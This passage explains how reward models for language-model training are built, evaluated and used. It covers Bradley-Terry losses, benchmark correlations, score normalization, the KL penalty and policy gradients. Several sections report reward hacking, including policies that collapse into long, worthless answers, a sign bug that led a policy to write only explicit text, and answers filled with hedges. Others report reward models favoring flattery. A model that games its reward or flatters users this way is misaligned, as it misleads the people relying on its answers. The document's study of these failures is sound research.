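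The training comparisons came from 47 different pairings of the systems that wrote the summaries, while the test comparisons came from 241, which made the test harder. Accuracy varied widely within the test set. The smallest model scored 51% on one batch of comparisons, hardly better than guessing, and 77% on another. Accuracy tended to be higher when the two scores were further apart, as expected from the Bradley-Terry formula, but it didn't match the formula exactly.

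Other tests suggest that reward models respond to meaning as well as style. Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in reference summaries, so that a summary might say the wrong person had ended a relationship. Their 6.7-billion-parameter model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. They had trained it only on summaries of Reddit posts, but its scores matched labelers' preferences between news summaries 66.5% of the time, almost as often as labelers agreed with each other (66.9%).

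### What next-token training contributes

A reward model could hardly learn all this from 64,000 comparisons if it also had to learn English from them. It learns language, and the subjects people ask about, through next-token training. Malik and colleagues found that differences between starting models carried over to the reward models built on them. Reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a model known for mathematics, did better on the mathematics questions than reward models ten times larger built on Llama-based models. On those questions, the choice of starting model mattered much more than the choice of preference data.

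The starting model's own token probabilities, however, are a poor substitute for a reward model. Stiennon and colleagues tested them on pairs of summaries from policies trained with human feedback. The summary with the higher log-probability under a supervised model was the one people preferred no more than 50% of the time. The reward model agreed with people 62% of the time on such pairs. Using a larger supervised model didn't reliably help.

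Reward training can also damage what the network learned earlier. The head starts with random weights, so its first updates to the network are partly arbitrary, and later ones can favor quirks of the comparison data. Yang and colleagues therefore kept the original output layer alongside the new head. Both use the same hidden states, and training minimizes a weighted sum of two losses:

loss = (1 − α) × reward loss + α × text loss

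The coefficient α sets the balance between the preference loss and the text loss. In the recommended version, the text loss is −log σ(β × log-likelihood of the preferred answer). When the quantity inside the sigmoid is well below zero, this is almost the same as β times the ordinary next-token loss. The hidden states then have to predict people's preferences and still be usable for predicting the next token.

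The table gives the percentage of preferences that the two-billion-parameter reward models predicted correctly. The test on familiar data used comparisons held out from the training collection. HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench contain different kinds of prompts and answers from that collection.

| Comparisons | Text loss | Familiar | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | No | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
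| 400,000 | Yes | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |
| 40,000 | No | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | Yes | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |

The added loss helped everywhere, especially on unfamiliar answers. On both unfamiliar tests, a model trained with it on 40,000 comparisons beat one trained without it on 400,000. The strongest alternative, averaging the scores of three reward models, did slightly better on MT-Bench (73.7%) with 400,000 comparisons, but it requires training all three models.

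On RewardBench, an older benchmark than RewardBench 2, results with a seven-billion-parameter model followed the same pattern. The text loss raised the average score from 76.3% to 79.5% with the larger dataset and from 68.2% to 78.3% with the smaller one. Results on the reasoning questions were less consistent, and in one of the two-billion-parameter designs, the text loss left accuracy on them unchanged with 400,000 comparisons. Yang and colleagues tested no model above ten billion parameters, so it remains uncertain how much the text loss would help larger models, which have more knowledge to preserve.

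According to Lambert, the researchers who introduced GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems, had already trained a model to judge whether solutions were correct while also training it on the next-token loss. Later projects dropped the next-token loss, and combining the two did not become standard. Given Yang and colleagues' results, the combination seems worth trying when comparisons are scarce or when the policy will write answers unlike those that labelers saw.

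### Length and other learned biases

A reward model can predict preferences well on average and still have systematic faults. The best known is a bias toward long answers. Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to improve summaries with small edits, then tested whether other people preferred the edited versions and whether reward models scored them higher. Across all edits, people preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time, and the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher 82.8% of the time. When the edit also shortened the summary, these rates fell to 76.4% for people and 62.6% for the reward model.

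People were less likely to favor an improvement if it shortened the text, and the reward model had the same tendency in a much stronger form. The training data showed only a slight preference for longer summaries. In the same dataset, Huang and colleagues found a median length of 32 tokens for the summaries that labelers chose and 30 for those they rejected. Length is easy for a network to detect, and it remains a usable clue when the network cannot determine which of two summaries is more accurate.

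*Preference Data*, another chapter of Lambert's textbook, lists further biases that can pass from the data to the model. Labelers may put too much weight on the opening of an answer, prefer certain formatting, or favor an answer that flatters the user or agrees with a mistaken belief. Developers can detect biases toward length and formatting fairly easily and correct for them, but flattery is harder because labeling instructions seldom mention it.

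These faults may not show up in the average accuracy. If longer answers are usually better in the test set too, a reward model that favors length will do well on the test. The bias becomes a problem when a policy learns to raise its score by adding words.

### Ratings and written judgments

Some developers train reward models on ratings instead of comparisons, a method called regression. The network has the same kind of head, but the loss is typically the squared difference between its output and the labeler's rating. If the labeler rated an answer 4 out of 5 and the head outputs 3, the loss is 1. Regression fixes both the zero point and the scale, so a score of 4 means the same thing for every prompt, unlike a Bradley-Terry score. However, the scores depend on how strict each labeler was.

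Ratings and preferences can be combined. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference (2024) adds human preferences to ratings, and *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* tests adding ratings of "good", "normal" or "bad" to preference data. Its reward model takes the probability of each rating from the language model's original output layer. On three benchmarks, adding the ratings raised average accuracy by between 0.3 and 1 percentage point, depending on the size of the model. Accuracy fell for all four model sizes on a fourth benchmark, RewardBench, whose questions may have leaked into training data. These results give little reason to expect large gains in ranking accuracy from adding ratings. The main advantage of ratings is that they give the scores an absolute meaning.

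A language model can also judge answers in writing, without a reward head. A developer gives it the prompt, two answers and instructions for judging them, and it writes an explanation followed by a verdict. Researchers call this a generative reward model, or "LLM-as-a-judge" when the model has had no special training for the task. The model judges by predicting the next token, which is what the whole network was originally trained to do. Developers can also read the explanation when a verdict looks wrong.

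A judge is slower than a scalar reward model, though, because it may generate hundreds of tokens, while the reward model runs once over a finished answer. If the judge can compare only two answers at a time, comparing every pair among 16 answers takes 120 judgments. Judges also have biases. A widely used prompt that Lambert reproduces includes instructions to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants.

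Neither type is clearly more accurate. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* includes results for two 27-billion-parameter DeepSeek models, one with a Bradley-Terry head and one that writes critiques. On the benchmarks other than RewardBench, the Bradley-Terry model averaged 64.3% and the critique-writing model 64.5%. The Bradley-Terry model scored higher on human preferences (68.3% against 64.7%) and on telling correct answers from incorrect ones (66.7% against 59.8%), while the critique-writing model scored higher on the remaining benchmark, RMB (69.0% against 57.9%).

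RewardBench 2 shows a similar split. Each of its main questions has one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25%. This is harder than choosing between two answers. A model that ranks the good answer above any given bad one 90% of the time would rank it first only 73% of the time if its errors were independent. In the results Malik and colleagues published in June 2025, Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model with only eight billion parameters, had the highest average, 84.1%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, working as a judge, averaged 79.5%. Gemini was better at mathematics (89.8% against 77.6%) and much worse at spotting off-topic answers (80.5% against 98.4%).

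Judges have kept improving. *R-Align* (2026) reports 87.9% on RewardBench 2 for Qwen3-14B, an open model that can run on modest hardware. But that evaluation was pairwise, so the figure can't be compared directly with Skywork's 84.1%.

### What a benchmark score predicts

Developers care about these benchmark scores only if a more accurate reward model leads to a better policy. Whether it does depends on how they use the reward model. The simplest use is best-of-N sampling, where a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one, without further training. Malik and colleagues tried this with 113 reward models and 16 answers per prompt. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the answers it picked was 0.87, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

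With PPO training, the link between a reward model's benchmark score and the policy's performance was much weaker. The same team used 17 reward models to train policies, starting from a model that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Very poor reward models produced poor policies, but reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies that averaged around 60.

Some high-scoring reward models failed to improve the policy. This usually happened when the reward model and the policy came from different starting models, or when the prompts in the preference data differed from those in PPO training. One possible reason is that answers differ in style between model families, and a reward model is most reliable on answers like those it trained on. Malik and colleagues advise developers to train their own model with a top reward model's recipe instead of downloading the finished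 network.

Earlier evidence was less encouraging still. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models of the time, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse results after reward training. Work from 2026 has not closed the gap:

- *R-Align* used two judges with similar benchmark scores, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, to train copies of the same policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on independent tests, while the other one collapsed.
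- *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences. The rank correlation between its scores and results after PPO was 0.37, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two existing benchmarks. All the published rank correlations are multiples of 1/35, as they would be for a ranking of only six reward models, so they are very uncertain.

Part of the problem is that accuracy counts every mistake equally. In the running example, a reward model that swaps A and B gets five of the six pairs right, and so does one that swaps C and D. The first will push the policy toward the vaguer answer. The second still scores A highest, and its mistake matters little if the policy is already moving away from both C and D. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) develops this point mathematically and proposes measures that weight each mistake by the harm it does to training.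 These measures usually predicted the trained policy's quality better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Scores of 0.02, 0.01, 0 and −0.01 put the four answers in the right order, but they give the policy almost the same reward for A as for D. Malik and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Razin and colleagues that found this spread also affects training. For now, a developer can use a benchmark to rule out bad reward models, but has to train a policy with each of the good ones to choose among them.

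### Where rewards come from now

Human comparisons are no longer the only source of rewards, and may not be the main one. In a December lecture, *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) lists three methods for training a model after pretraining: SFT, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the third, software checks the result, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running tests on a program.

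The share of the total reward that comes from each source is not public. Lambert writes that even the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. Many teams new to the method rely on AI judges or existing reward models instead of collecting their own human comparisons, partly because of the cost. Lambert puts a small contract for human preference data at about $500,000, and the early batches are often unusable.

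According to Lambert, reinforcement learning now uses more computing power than pretraining on balance, with models training in around a million environments. Beam, a model released in October 2026, made more than 100 million attempts at tasks during training. InstructGPT's labelers ranked at most nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, or fewer than 300,000 answers. People cannot have directly judged more than a tiny fraction of Beam's attempts. A reward model trained on human comparisons could have scored them, but automatic checks are a more natural choice when results can be verified.

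Automatic checks also have a practical advantage. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a rule stays valid however much the policy improves, while developers have to update a learned reward model as the policy's answers change.

The categories also overlap. An AI judge may follow a rubric, a list of criteria written by people, and its own training probably included human preferences. Conversely, a dataset of "preferences" may contain no human judgments. Lambert describes making pairs by asking a model for a poem about a goldfish twice, once with the instruction to start every sentence with the letter g and once without. The first poem becomes the preferred answer to the prompt with the instruction. A reward model can train on such pairs with the same loss, and its scores look no different from those learned from people.

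Human comparisons remain most useful where no program can check the answer. A program could verify that an explanation of the sky's color is one sentence long, as the prompt requires, but it would have difficulty detecting that answer A explains more than answer B.

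## Adjusting the score before it is used as a reward

Developers usually adjust raw scores like 2, 1, 0 and −1 before training a policy on them. They choose a zero point, and sometimes a scale, and give unfinished answers a fixed low score. They then subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which keeps the policy close to what it learned from next-token training.

### A zero point and a scale

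The rankings do not determine a reward model's zero point, which varies widely in practice. Huang and colleagues trained reward models of three sizes on the same comparisons, and the average scores on validation summaries were 2.1, 0.9 and 4.8. For the middle size, the average score had a standard deviation of 2.4 across four runs that differed only in their random seed. The spread of individual scores also varied, with a standard deviation of 1.4 for the middle size and 1.9 for the largest.

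Ziegler and colleagues shifted and rescaled the scores so that those for the original language model's answers had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. This kept the scale steady when they retrained the reward model in the middle of a run. If the scores of A, B, C and D, which have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.118, were typical of the original model's answers, they would become 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

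Stiennon et al. and Ouyang et al. subtracted a constant from the scores, without rescaling them, so that human-written answers averaged 0. If human-written answers average 0.5 in the running example, the four scores become 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. An answer then gets a positive reward only if the reward model scores it higher than the average human-written answer.

Each prompt's scores may be shifted by a different amount, so adjusting every score by the same constant cannot correct for this. In an example from Huang and colleagues, human-written summaries of two Reddit posts scored −1.66 and 1.34. The second summary may be better, or scores for that post may be higher in general, and we can't tell which from these two scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends subtracting the average score of the current policy's answers to the same prompt, which removes the shift.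 The next section covers an algorithm that does this within a group of answers.

The zero point also matters when the score is divided by the answer's length, which the same guide lists as a remedy for the bias toward long answers. If the score is negative, lengthening a bad answer would raise its reward. A score of −1.5 becomes −0.15 for a ten-token answer but −0.03 for a fifty-token one.

Rescaling during training has a less certain benefit. Huang and colleagues tried dividing the rewards in each small batch by their standard deviation. Policies trained this way produced shorter summaries, which an AI judge chose less often. Among summaries of similar length, policies trained with and without rescaling did about equally well.

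### Answers that never end

Answers without an end-of-text token have no valid score, so they need a fixed one. Huang and colleagues had the policy generate 53 tokens for every summary and cut the text at the first end-of-text token. If there was none, they gave the summary a reward of −1. This also discouraged summaries that ran past the limit. Ziegler and colleagues had earlier given −1 to story continuations that had no period between tokens 16 and 24.

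Whether a score of −1 works as a penalty depends on where the zero point is. In the running example, D's centered score is −1.5, so a policy about to write D would get a higher reward by rambling until it ran out of space. Real scores can also fall far below the penalty. Huang and colleagues show two summaries from an SFT model that their largest reward model scored at −3.4 and −4.0.

Huang and colleagues found that their final policies learned to end their answers, and they credit their use of a separate padding token. Many developers use the same token to end an answer and to pad short ones. Because the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss ignores padding, it then ignores the real ending too, and the model never learns to stop.

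### The KL penalty

Training a policy to raise its score can move its answers far from the kind that the reward model scores reliably. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy without any constraint to write positive text, it produced strings such as "easily easily easily". Developers therefore reduce the score by an amount that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from the reference model's.

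They measure this distance by KL divergence. For a policy π and a reference model ρ, it is

KL(π, ρ) = Σ_y π(y) log [π(y) / ρ(y)]

where the sum covers every possible answer y to the prompt. It is 0 if the two models give every answer the same probability, and positive otherwise. Suppose the reference model gives A, B, C and D a probability of 0.25 each. A policy that writes A half the time and B the other half has a divergence of log 2, or 0.69. A policy that always writes A has a divergence of log 4, or 1.39.

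Real text has far too many possible answers for anyone to compute this sum. But each term has the weight π(y), so the sum is simply the average of log [π(y) / ρ(y)] over answers that the policy writes. Training can use the log ratio of each sampled answer as an estimate. Maximizing the average score minus β times the divergence therefore means giving each answer the reward

R(y) = r(y) − β log [π(y) / ρ(y)]

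The coefficient β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. An answer's log ratio is the sum of its tokens' log ratios. Developers usually subtract each token's part of the penalty from that token's reward and add the reward model's score at the last token.

Suppose, for simplicity, that answer A has three tokens, its centered score is 1.5, and β is 0.1.

| Token | Log ratio | Penalty term | Score | Reward |
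|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3 | −0.03 | | −0.03 |
| Second | 0.5 | −0.05 | | −0.05 |
| Third | −0.1 | +0.01 | 1.5 | 1.51 |
| Total | 0.7 | −0.07 | 1.5 | 1.43 |

A log ratio of 0.3 means the policy gives the first token 1.35 times the probability the reference model gives it. The third token is less likely under the policy than under the reference model, so it receives a small bonus. Individual tokens can receive bonuses, but the average penalty over all the policy's answers is never negative.

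Splitting the logarithm shows how the penalty brings next-token training into the reward:

R(y) = r(y) + β log ρ(y) − β log π(y)

The middle term is β times the answer's log-likelihood under the reference model. Pretraining and SFT raised this quantity for the texts they used, and the reference model stays frozen during reward training, so the policy still gets more reward for text that next-token training made likely. The last term favors answers to which the policy assigns low probability. Stiennon and colleagues describe this as an entropy bonus, which encourages exploration and discourages the policy from producing only one kind of answer.

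The KL penalty protects fluency better than it protects quality. A bug in Ziegler and colleagues' code once reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the policy kept writing natural language while being trained to get the lowest ratings. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the policy soon wrote only that, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

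### The best policy under the penalty

For any set of scores, one formula gives the policy with the highest average penalized reward:

π\*(y) = ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof of this older result. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log [π\*(y) / ρ(y)] + β log Z

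When this replaces r(y) in the penalized reward, ρ cancels:

R(y) = β log Z − β log [π(y) / π\*(y)]

Averaged over the policy's answers, the reward is β log Z − β KL(π, π\*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is 0 only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the policy with the highest average reward. A later section describes a training method that uses the rearranged formula instead of a separate reward model.

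If the reference model gives the four answers equal probabilities, the best policies are:

| Answer | Score | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.644 | 0.99995 |
| B | 1 | 0.237 | 0.00005 |
| C | 0 | 0.087 | about 0 |
| D | −1 | 0.032 | about 0 |

With β at 1, the probabilities equal the chances that a labeler picks each answer as the best of four, because both are a softmax over the scores. This policy has an average score of 1.49 and a divergence of 0.44, so its penalized reward is 1.05. Always writing A would raise the average score to 2 but lower the penalized reward to 0.61.

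In the formula, adding a constant to every score for a prompt multiplies all the weights by the same factor, which Z cancels, so the best policy stays the same. Doubling the scores has the same effect on the best policy as halving β, so a value of β means little without the scale of the scores.

Equal reference probabilities are unrealistic, and they hide how much the result owes to earlier training. Suppose the reference model gives A a probability of one in a million, B 0.3, C 0.3 and D the rest. With β at 0.1, A's one-point lead over B multiplies its odds by about 22,000, but that isn't enough to overcome the difference in starting probabilities. The best policy writes B 93% of the time and A only 7% of the time. An answer with a reference probability of exactly zero stays at zero whatever its score, as Sargood, Gallup and colleagues (2026), in *Steered Not Stirred*, note for all reweighting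 of this kind. (Their β is the inverse of the one here, so a larger value means a weaker pull toward the reference model.)

In practice, training moves the policy toward π\* without fully reaching it. On a task with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimal policy's reward by drawing many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After two million training continuations, the length of their main runs, the trained policy's reward was still clearly below this estimate. Longer training closed most of the gap.

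### The formula as a Bayesian update

Korbak, Perez and Buckley also interpreted the formula as Bayesian inference in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022). Bayesian inference starts with a prior probability for each possibility, multiplies it by how well that possibility fits new evidence, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The rescaled probabilities are called the posterior. Here the reference model is the prior, the evidence is the assumption that the answer is a good one, exp(r/β) measures how well an answer fits that evidence, and π\* is the posterior.

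On this view, the KL penalty is there so that the policy updates what it learned from next-token training instead of starting again. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes β, the strength of the penalty, in these terms. A strong penalty keeps the update modest, while a very weak one amounts to assuming the reward is almost certainly true.

The penalty measures the divergence from the policy to the reference model, where training starts. Training as a whole reduces a different divergence, from the policy to π\*, as Korbak points out in the thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024). As the policy gets closer to π\*, it usually moves further from the reference model.

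The Bayesian interpretation doesn't make the reward trustworthy. If the reward model gives a fluent falsehood a high score, the update will make that falsehood more likely. The interpretation also doesn't define "good", since exp(r/β) is not the probability of any particular event.

### Making very high scores count for less

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, supplied a definition. They call an answer good if it would be preferred to a chosen reference answer with score r_ref. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability of that as σ(r − r_ref). For the policy to update on the answer being good, exp(u/β) has to equal this probability raised to the power 1/β, so the reward has to be

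u = log σ(r − r_ref)

This log-sigmoid reward rises almost one-for-one with the score when an answer is well below the reference score, and levels off above it. With r_ref at 0.5, the rewards for A, B, C and D are −0.20, −0.47, −0.97 and −1.70. The one-point gaps between scores become reward gaps of 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73, so replacing D with C raises the reward more than replacing B with A. With β at 1 and equal reference probabilities, the best policy produces the four answers with probabilities 0.409, 0.311, 0.189 and 0.091.

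The adjustment matters most at the top of the scale. Suppose one answer beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With β at 1, the second answer's odds relative to the first rise by a factor of 10 using raw scores, but only 1.01 using the log-sigmoid. A reward model probably can't distinguish such answers reliably, so the smaller increase seems more sensible.

Wang and colleagues trained small PaLM 2 policies to be helpful or harmless. For helpfulness, they estimated each prompt's r_ref so that about 85% of the SFT model's answers would score below it. At every level of KL divergence, the log-sigmoid reward produced larger improvements over the SFT model than raw scores did, according to two AI judges. Policies trained with the log-sigmoid reward also relied less on habits that the reward model favored, such as formatting answers as lists.

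Both parts of the transformation were necessary. Centering alone made no difference, as expected from the formula for the best policy. Using the log-sigmoid without a separate reference for each prompt made results worse, because it then starts to flatten the scores at an arbitrary point.

The transformation also changes the result of adding two rewards. Suppose one answer beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another beats it 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. The raw scores add up to the same total for both answers. Adding the log-sigmoid rewards is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which treats the two judgments of an answer as independent. The product is 1.8 times as large for the balanced answer, so that answer gets the higher total reward.

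Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared more of these adjustments in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. They proposed using the probability σ(r − r_ref) itself as the reward, averaged over several reference answers. In the running example, this gives A, B, C and D rewards of 0.82, 0.62, 0.38 and 0.18. They trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 policy with PPO for one pass through about 33,000 prompts, with β at 0.005, and used an AI judge to compare the results with the SFT model's.

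| Reward | Wins against SFT, adjusted for length | Length relative to SFT | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2.2 | 1.93 |
| Mean 0, variance 1 | 0.03% | 3.5 | 1.51 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation from the mean | 0% | 3.4 | 1.26 |
| Rescaled between lowest and highest so far | 67.0% | 1.3 | 4.88 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1.7 | 4.82 |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% | 1.3 | 5.06 |

The SFT model scored 4.56 on MT-Bench. The first three policies had collapsed by the end of training and wrote long, almost worthless answers. Clipping may have failed because its limits moved. If the mean rises with the policy's scores, the highest permitted reward rises too. A fixed ceiling on the raw score did help in a separate test.

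These results overstate the value of the sigmoid. It shrinks a one-point gap to at most 0.245, so the same β gives the KL penalty at least four times as much weight relative to the score. Part of the gain may therefore come from a stronger KL penalty. Fu and colleagues found that raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 with raw scores also improved the win rate. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing policies at equal divergence. The table also shows the policies after a full pass, whereas a developer could have stopped earlier. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the sigmoid did little to improve the best point in training. It mainly made the results less sensitive to when training stopped.

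The benefit also varied with the model and the algorithm. Raw scores led to collapse with Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, but not with Qwen3-4B-Base. The sigmoid helped less with GRPO than with PPO, which uses a network called a value model to predict the reward still to come. GRPO has no value model, so this result fits the team's explanation that very large rewards make a value model hard to train.

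Two methods from 2026 change the scores more radically:

- *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) groups scores into a few levels and ignores the differences within each level. If A and B share a level, the policy gains nothing by replacing B with A, but it also can't profit from a meaningless difference between them. On one prompt, the raw scores taught the policy to fill its answers with hedges, while the grouped scores led to a sensible response with less hedging. The grouping sometimes reduced the reward model's accuracy.
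- *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) replaces a score with the share of reference answers that score lower, so any adjustment that preserves the order has no effect. It then applies a curve that is steepest near the top, the opposite of what the log-sigmoid does. The share is hard to estimate there. An answer that truly beats 99% of reference answers has a 74% chance of beating all 30 in a sample and receiving the maximum. Since training reuses the same reference answers, the error never averages out.

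Developers disagree about whether differences between the best answers should count for less or more. Wang and colleagues provide the most careful evidence for making them count for less when the reward model is trained on human comparisons, but their policies and reward models were small.

### Setting beta

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different divergences. In some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and adjusted β during training:

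error = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

If the target is 10 and the current divergence is 12, the error is 0.2 and β rises by 2%. If the divergence is 9, β falls by 1%. The targets were 10 for positive text and 6 for descriptive text. A divergence of 10 over a 24-token continuation means a typical token is about 1.5 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model. For summaries, the team used fixed β values of 0.1 and 0.03.

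Ouyang and colleagues set the penalty's weight to 0.02 by default and had people rate outputs from models trained with a range of other values. Values between 0.01 and 0.02 worked best, and both 0 and 2 did poorly. At 2, a one-point advantage in score multiplies an answer's odds by only 1.65, so training changes the policy little. A strong penalty also failed to restore skills that the model had lost in reward training, which a later section discusses.

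With a penalty coefficient of 0.02, a one-point advantage in score would multiply an answer's odds by e⁵⁰, a 22-digit number, under the formula for the best policy. The penalty would then do little to stop the policy from producing the highest-scoring answer, unless that answer was astronomically unlikely under the reference model. In practice, policies stay closer to the reference model, partly because developers stop training long before the policy reaches the optimum.

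Huang and colleagues found that a small β can give little protection. With β at 0.05, two runs of their smallest model reached divergences of about 50 and 85, so the penalty subtracted 2.5 and 4.3 points from their rewards. Their penalized rewards were still higher than those of the other runs, because their scores from the reward model had risen by more than the penalty. An AI judge preferred the two runs' summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time.

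Stopping training early may work about as well as an explicit penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* cites a finding that, at the same divergence, a penalty raises the reward model's score but not the true reward. The InstructGPT sweep had a poor result at β = 0, which is compatible with this finding if the penalty helps mainly by limiting how far the policy drifts in a run of fixed length.

### Training without the penalty

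Some recent work uses a very small β or sets it to 0. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) trains models to follow instructions that software can check, such as a limit on length. Its default β is 0.001, a twentieth of InstructGPT's. A version with β set to 0 still limited reward hacking, in which answers earn high rewards without really being better.

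That version still used the reference model, however. The method calibrates its reward with the reference model's probabilities, so each answer needs one run through that model, compared with two in the penalized version. The result shows that a reward can limit drift without a KL penalty, but not that training can safely ignore the policy's starting point.

The case for removing the penalty is also stronger when software provides the reward, because its checks stay valid as the policy changes. A policy can still pass a length check with bad text, however. For rewards learned from human rankings, InstructGPT's sweep of β is direct evidence against setting it to zero, though the sweep dates from 2022 and used scores that had been centered but not otherwise adjusted.

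## How a reward raises or lowers next-token probabilities

A reward is one number for a whole answer, but training can only change the network's weights, which set the probabilities of single tokens. The policy gradient is the rule that connects the two. It is the next-token gradient multiplied by a number, so reward training can reuse most of the SFT procedure.

### Deriving the policy gradient

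Reward training tries to raise the policy's average reward. For one prompt, that average is

J = Σ_y π(y) R(y)

where π(y) is the probability that the policy writes answer y, and R(y) is the reward for it. Changing the weights changes these probabilities but not the quality of any particular answer, so the gradient of J is Σ_y R(y) ∇π(y). (The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the list of slopes with respect to every weight.) To turn this sum into something that a developer can estimate, use the derivative of a logarithm, ∇log π(y) = ∇π(y) / π(y), which means that ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y). Substituting this gives

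∇J = Σ_y π(y) R(y) ∇log π(y)

The weight π(y) makes the sum an average over the policy's answers, as with the KL divergence. A developer can therefore estimate the sum by sampling answers from the policy, scoring them, and averaging R(y) ∇log π(y). Williams published this estimator in 1992 under the name REINFORCE.

The log-likelihood of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the gradient also splits into tokens:

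R(y) ∇log π(y) = Σ_t R(y) ∇log π(y_t | prompt and earlier tokens)

The right-hand side is what next-token training computes for a text, multiplied by R(y). Training therefore pushes the logit of the token that the policy wrote by R × (1 − p) and the logit of every other token by −R × pᵢ.

R(y) enters the formula as a number. No gradient passes through the reward model, whose weights stay fixed, and a program or a person could supply the number instead. The drawback is that the number doesn't show which words led to the score. If answer A gets a weight of 2, so does every token in it.

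The penalized reward contains log π(y), which depends on the policy's weights. Training can still treat the reward as a constant, because the extra term in the gradient, −β ∇log π(y), averages to zero over answers sampled from the policy.

### One gradient, different weights

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, puts SFT, PPO and GRPO into one formula. The three methods differ in where the text comes from and in a coefficient that multiplies each token's gradient. In SFT, people usually supply the text and the coefficient is always 1. In reward training, the policy generates the text, and the coefficient varies in size and can be positive or negative.

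The effect of training on a text depends as much on where the text came from as on its coefficient. Suppose that only three tokens can come next, with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and that the policy trains on its own samples, each with a coefficient of 1. The push on the first token's logit is +0.8 when the policy draws that token and −0.2 when it draws either of the others. The average push is 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0, and the same holds for the other two tokens. Training a policy on all its own samples with the same coefficient therefore leaves it unchanged on average.

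The average pushes on token i's logit make the contrast plain:

- next-token training: qᵢ − pᵢ, where qᵢ is how often the token comes next in the training text
- reward training: pᵢ × (rᵢ − r̄), where rᵢ is the average reward after choosing token i, and r̄ is the average over all tokens

Suppose the policy gives a useful token a probability of 0.001 in a position where people use it 10% of the time. Next-token training raises the token's logit by 0.099. If the token earns one point more than average, reward training raises its logit by only 0.001, because the policy rarely samples it. Reward training therefore depends on earlier next-token training to make good answers likely enough to sample.

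Some methods fall between the two. RAFT has the policy write several answers, keeps the one with the highest score, and trains on it with the ordinary next-token loss. For A, B, C and D, its weights are 1, 0, 0 and 0. *DeepSeekMath* tested a similar method on mathematics, keeping correct answers instead of high-scoring ones. Early in training, using answers from the frozen SFT model gave results about as good as using answers from the current policy, but the results were clearly worse later, once the two models had diverged.

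### Why training subtracts a baseline

Scores of 7, 6, 5 and 4 fit the ranking as well as 2, 1, 0 and −1 do, but because the first four are all positive, using them as weights would make training push up the probability of every answer it sampled, including D.

Adding a constant to every reward makes no difference on average, because it adds that constant times the average of ∇log π(y), which is zero. But each training update uses only a few samples. Suppose the choice among the four answers is a single token, and the policy gives each answer a probability of 0.25. If the policy writes D, a reward of 4 pushes D's logit up by 3, although the average push on it is −0.375. Only the updates from A, B and C, which push D's logit down, eventually correct this.

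Developers reduce this noise by subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the policy's expected reward on the prompt, from each reward. The result is called the advantage. In this example, subtracting the average reward of 5.5 gives advantages of 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. This reduces the variance of the update by a factor of about 37, so one sample is as informative as about 37 were before.

To act as a constant, the baseline must not depend on which answer the policy writes. REINFORCE can use a running average of past rewards, and PPO uses the value model's prediction. A simpler choice is to have the policy write several answers to the same prompt and compare each answer's reward with the rewards of the others. This also removes any shift in the scores that is specific to the prompt.

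### Advantages for the four answers

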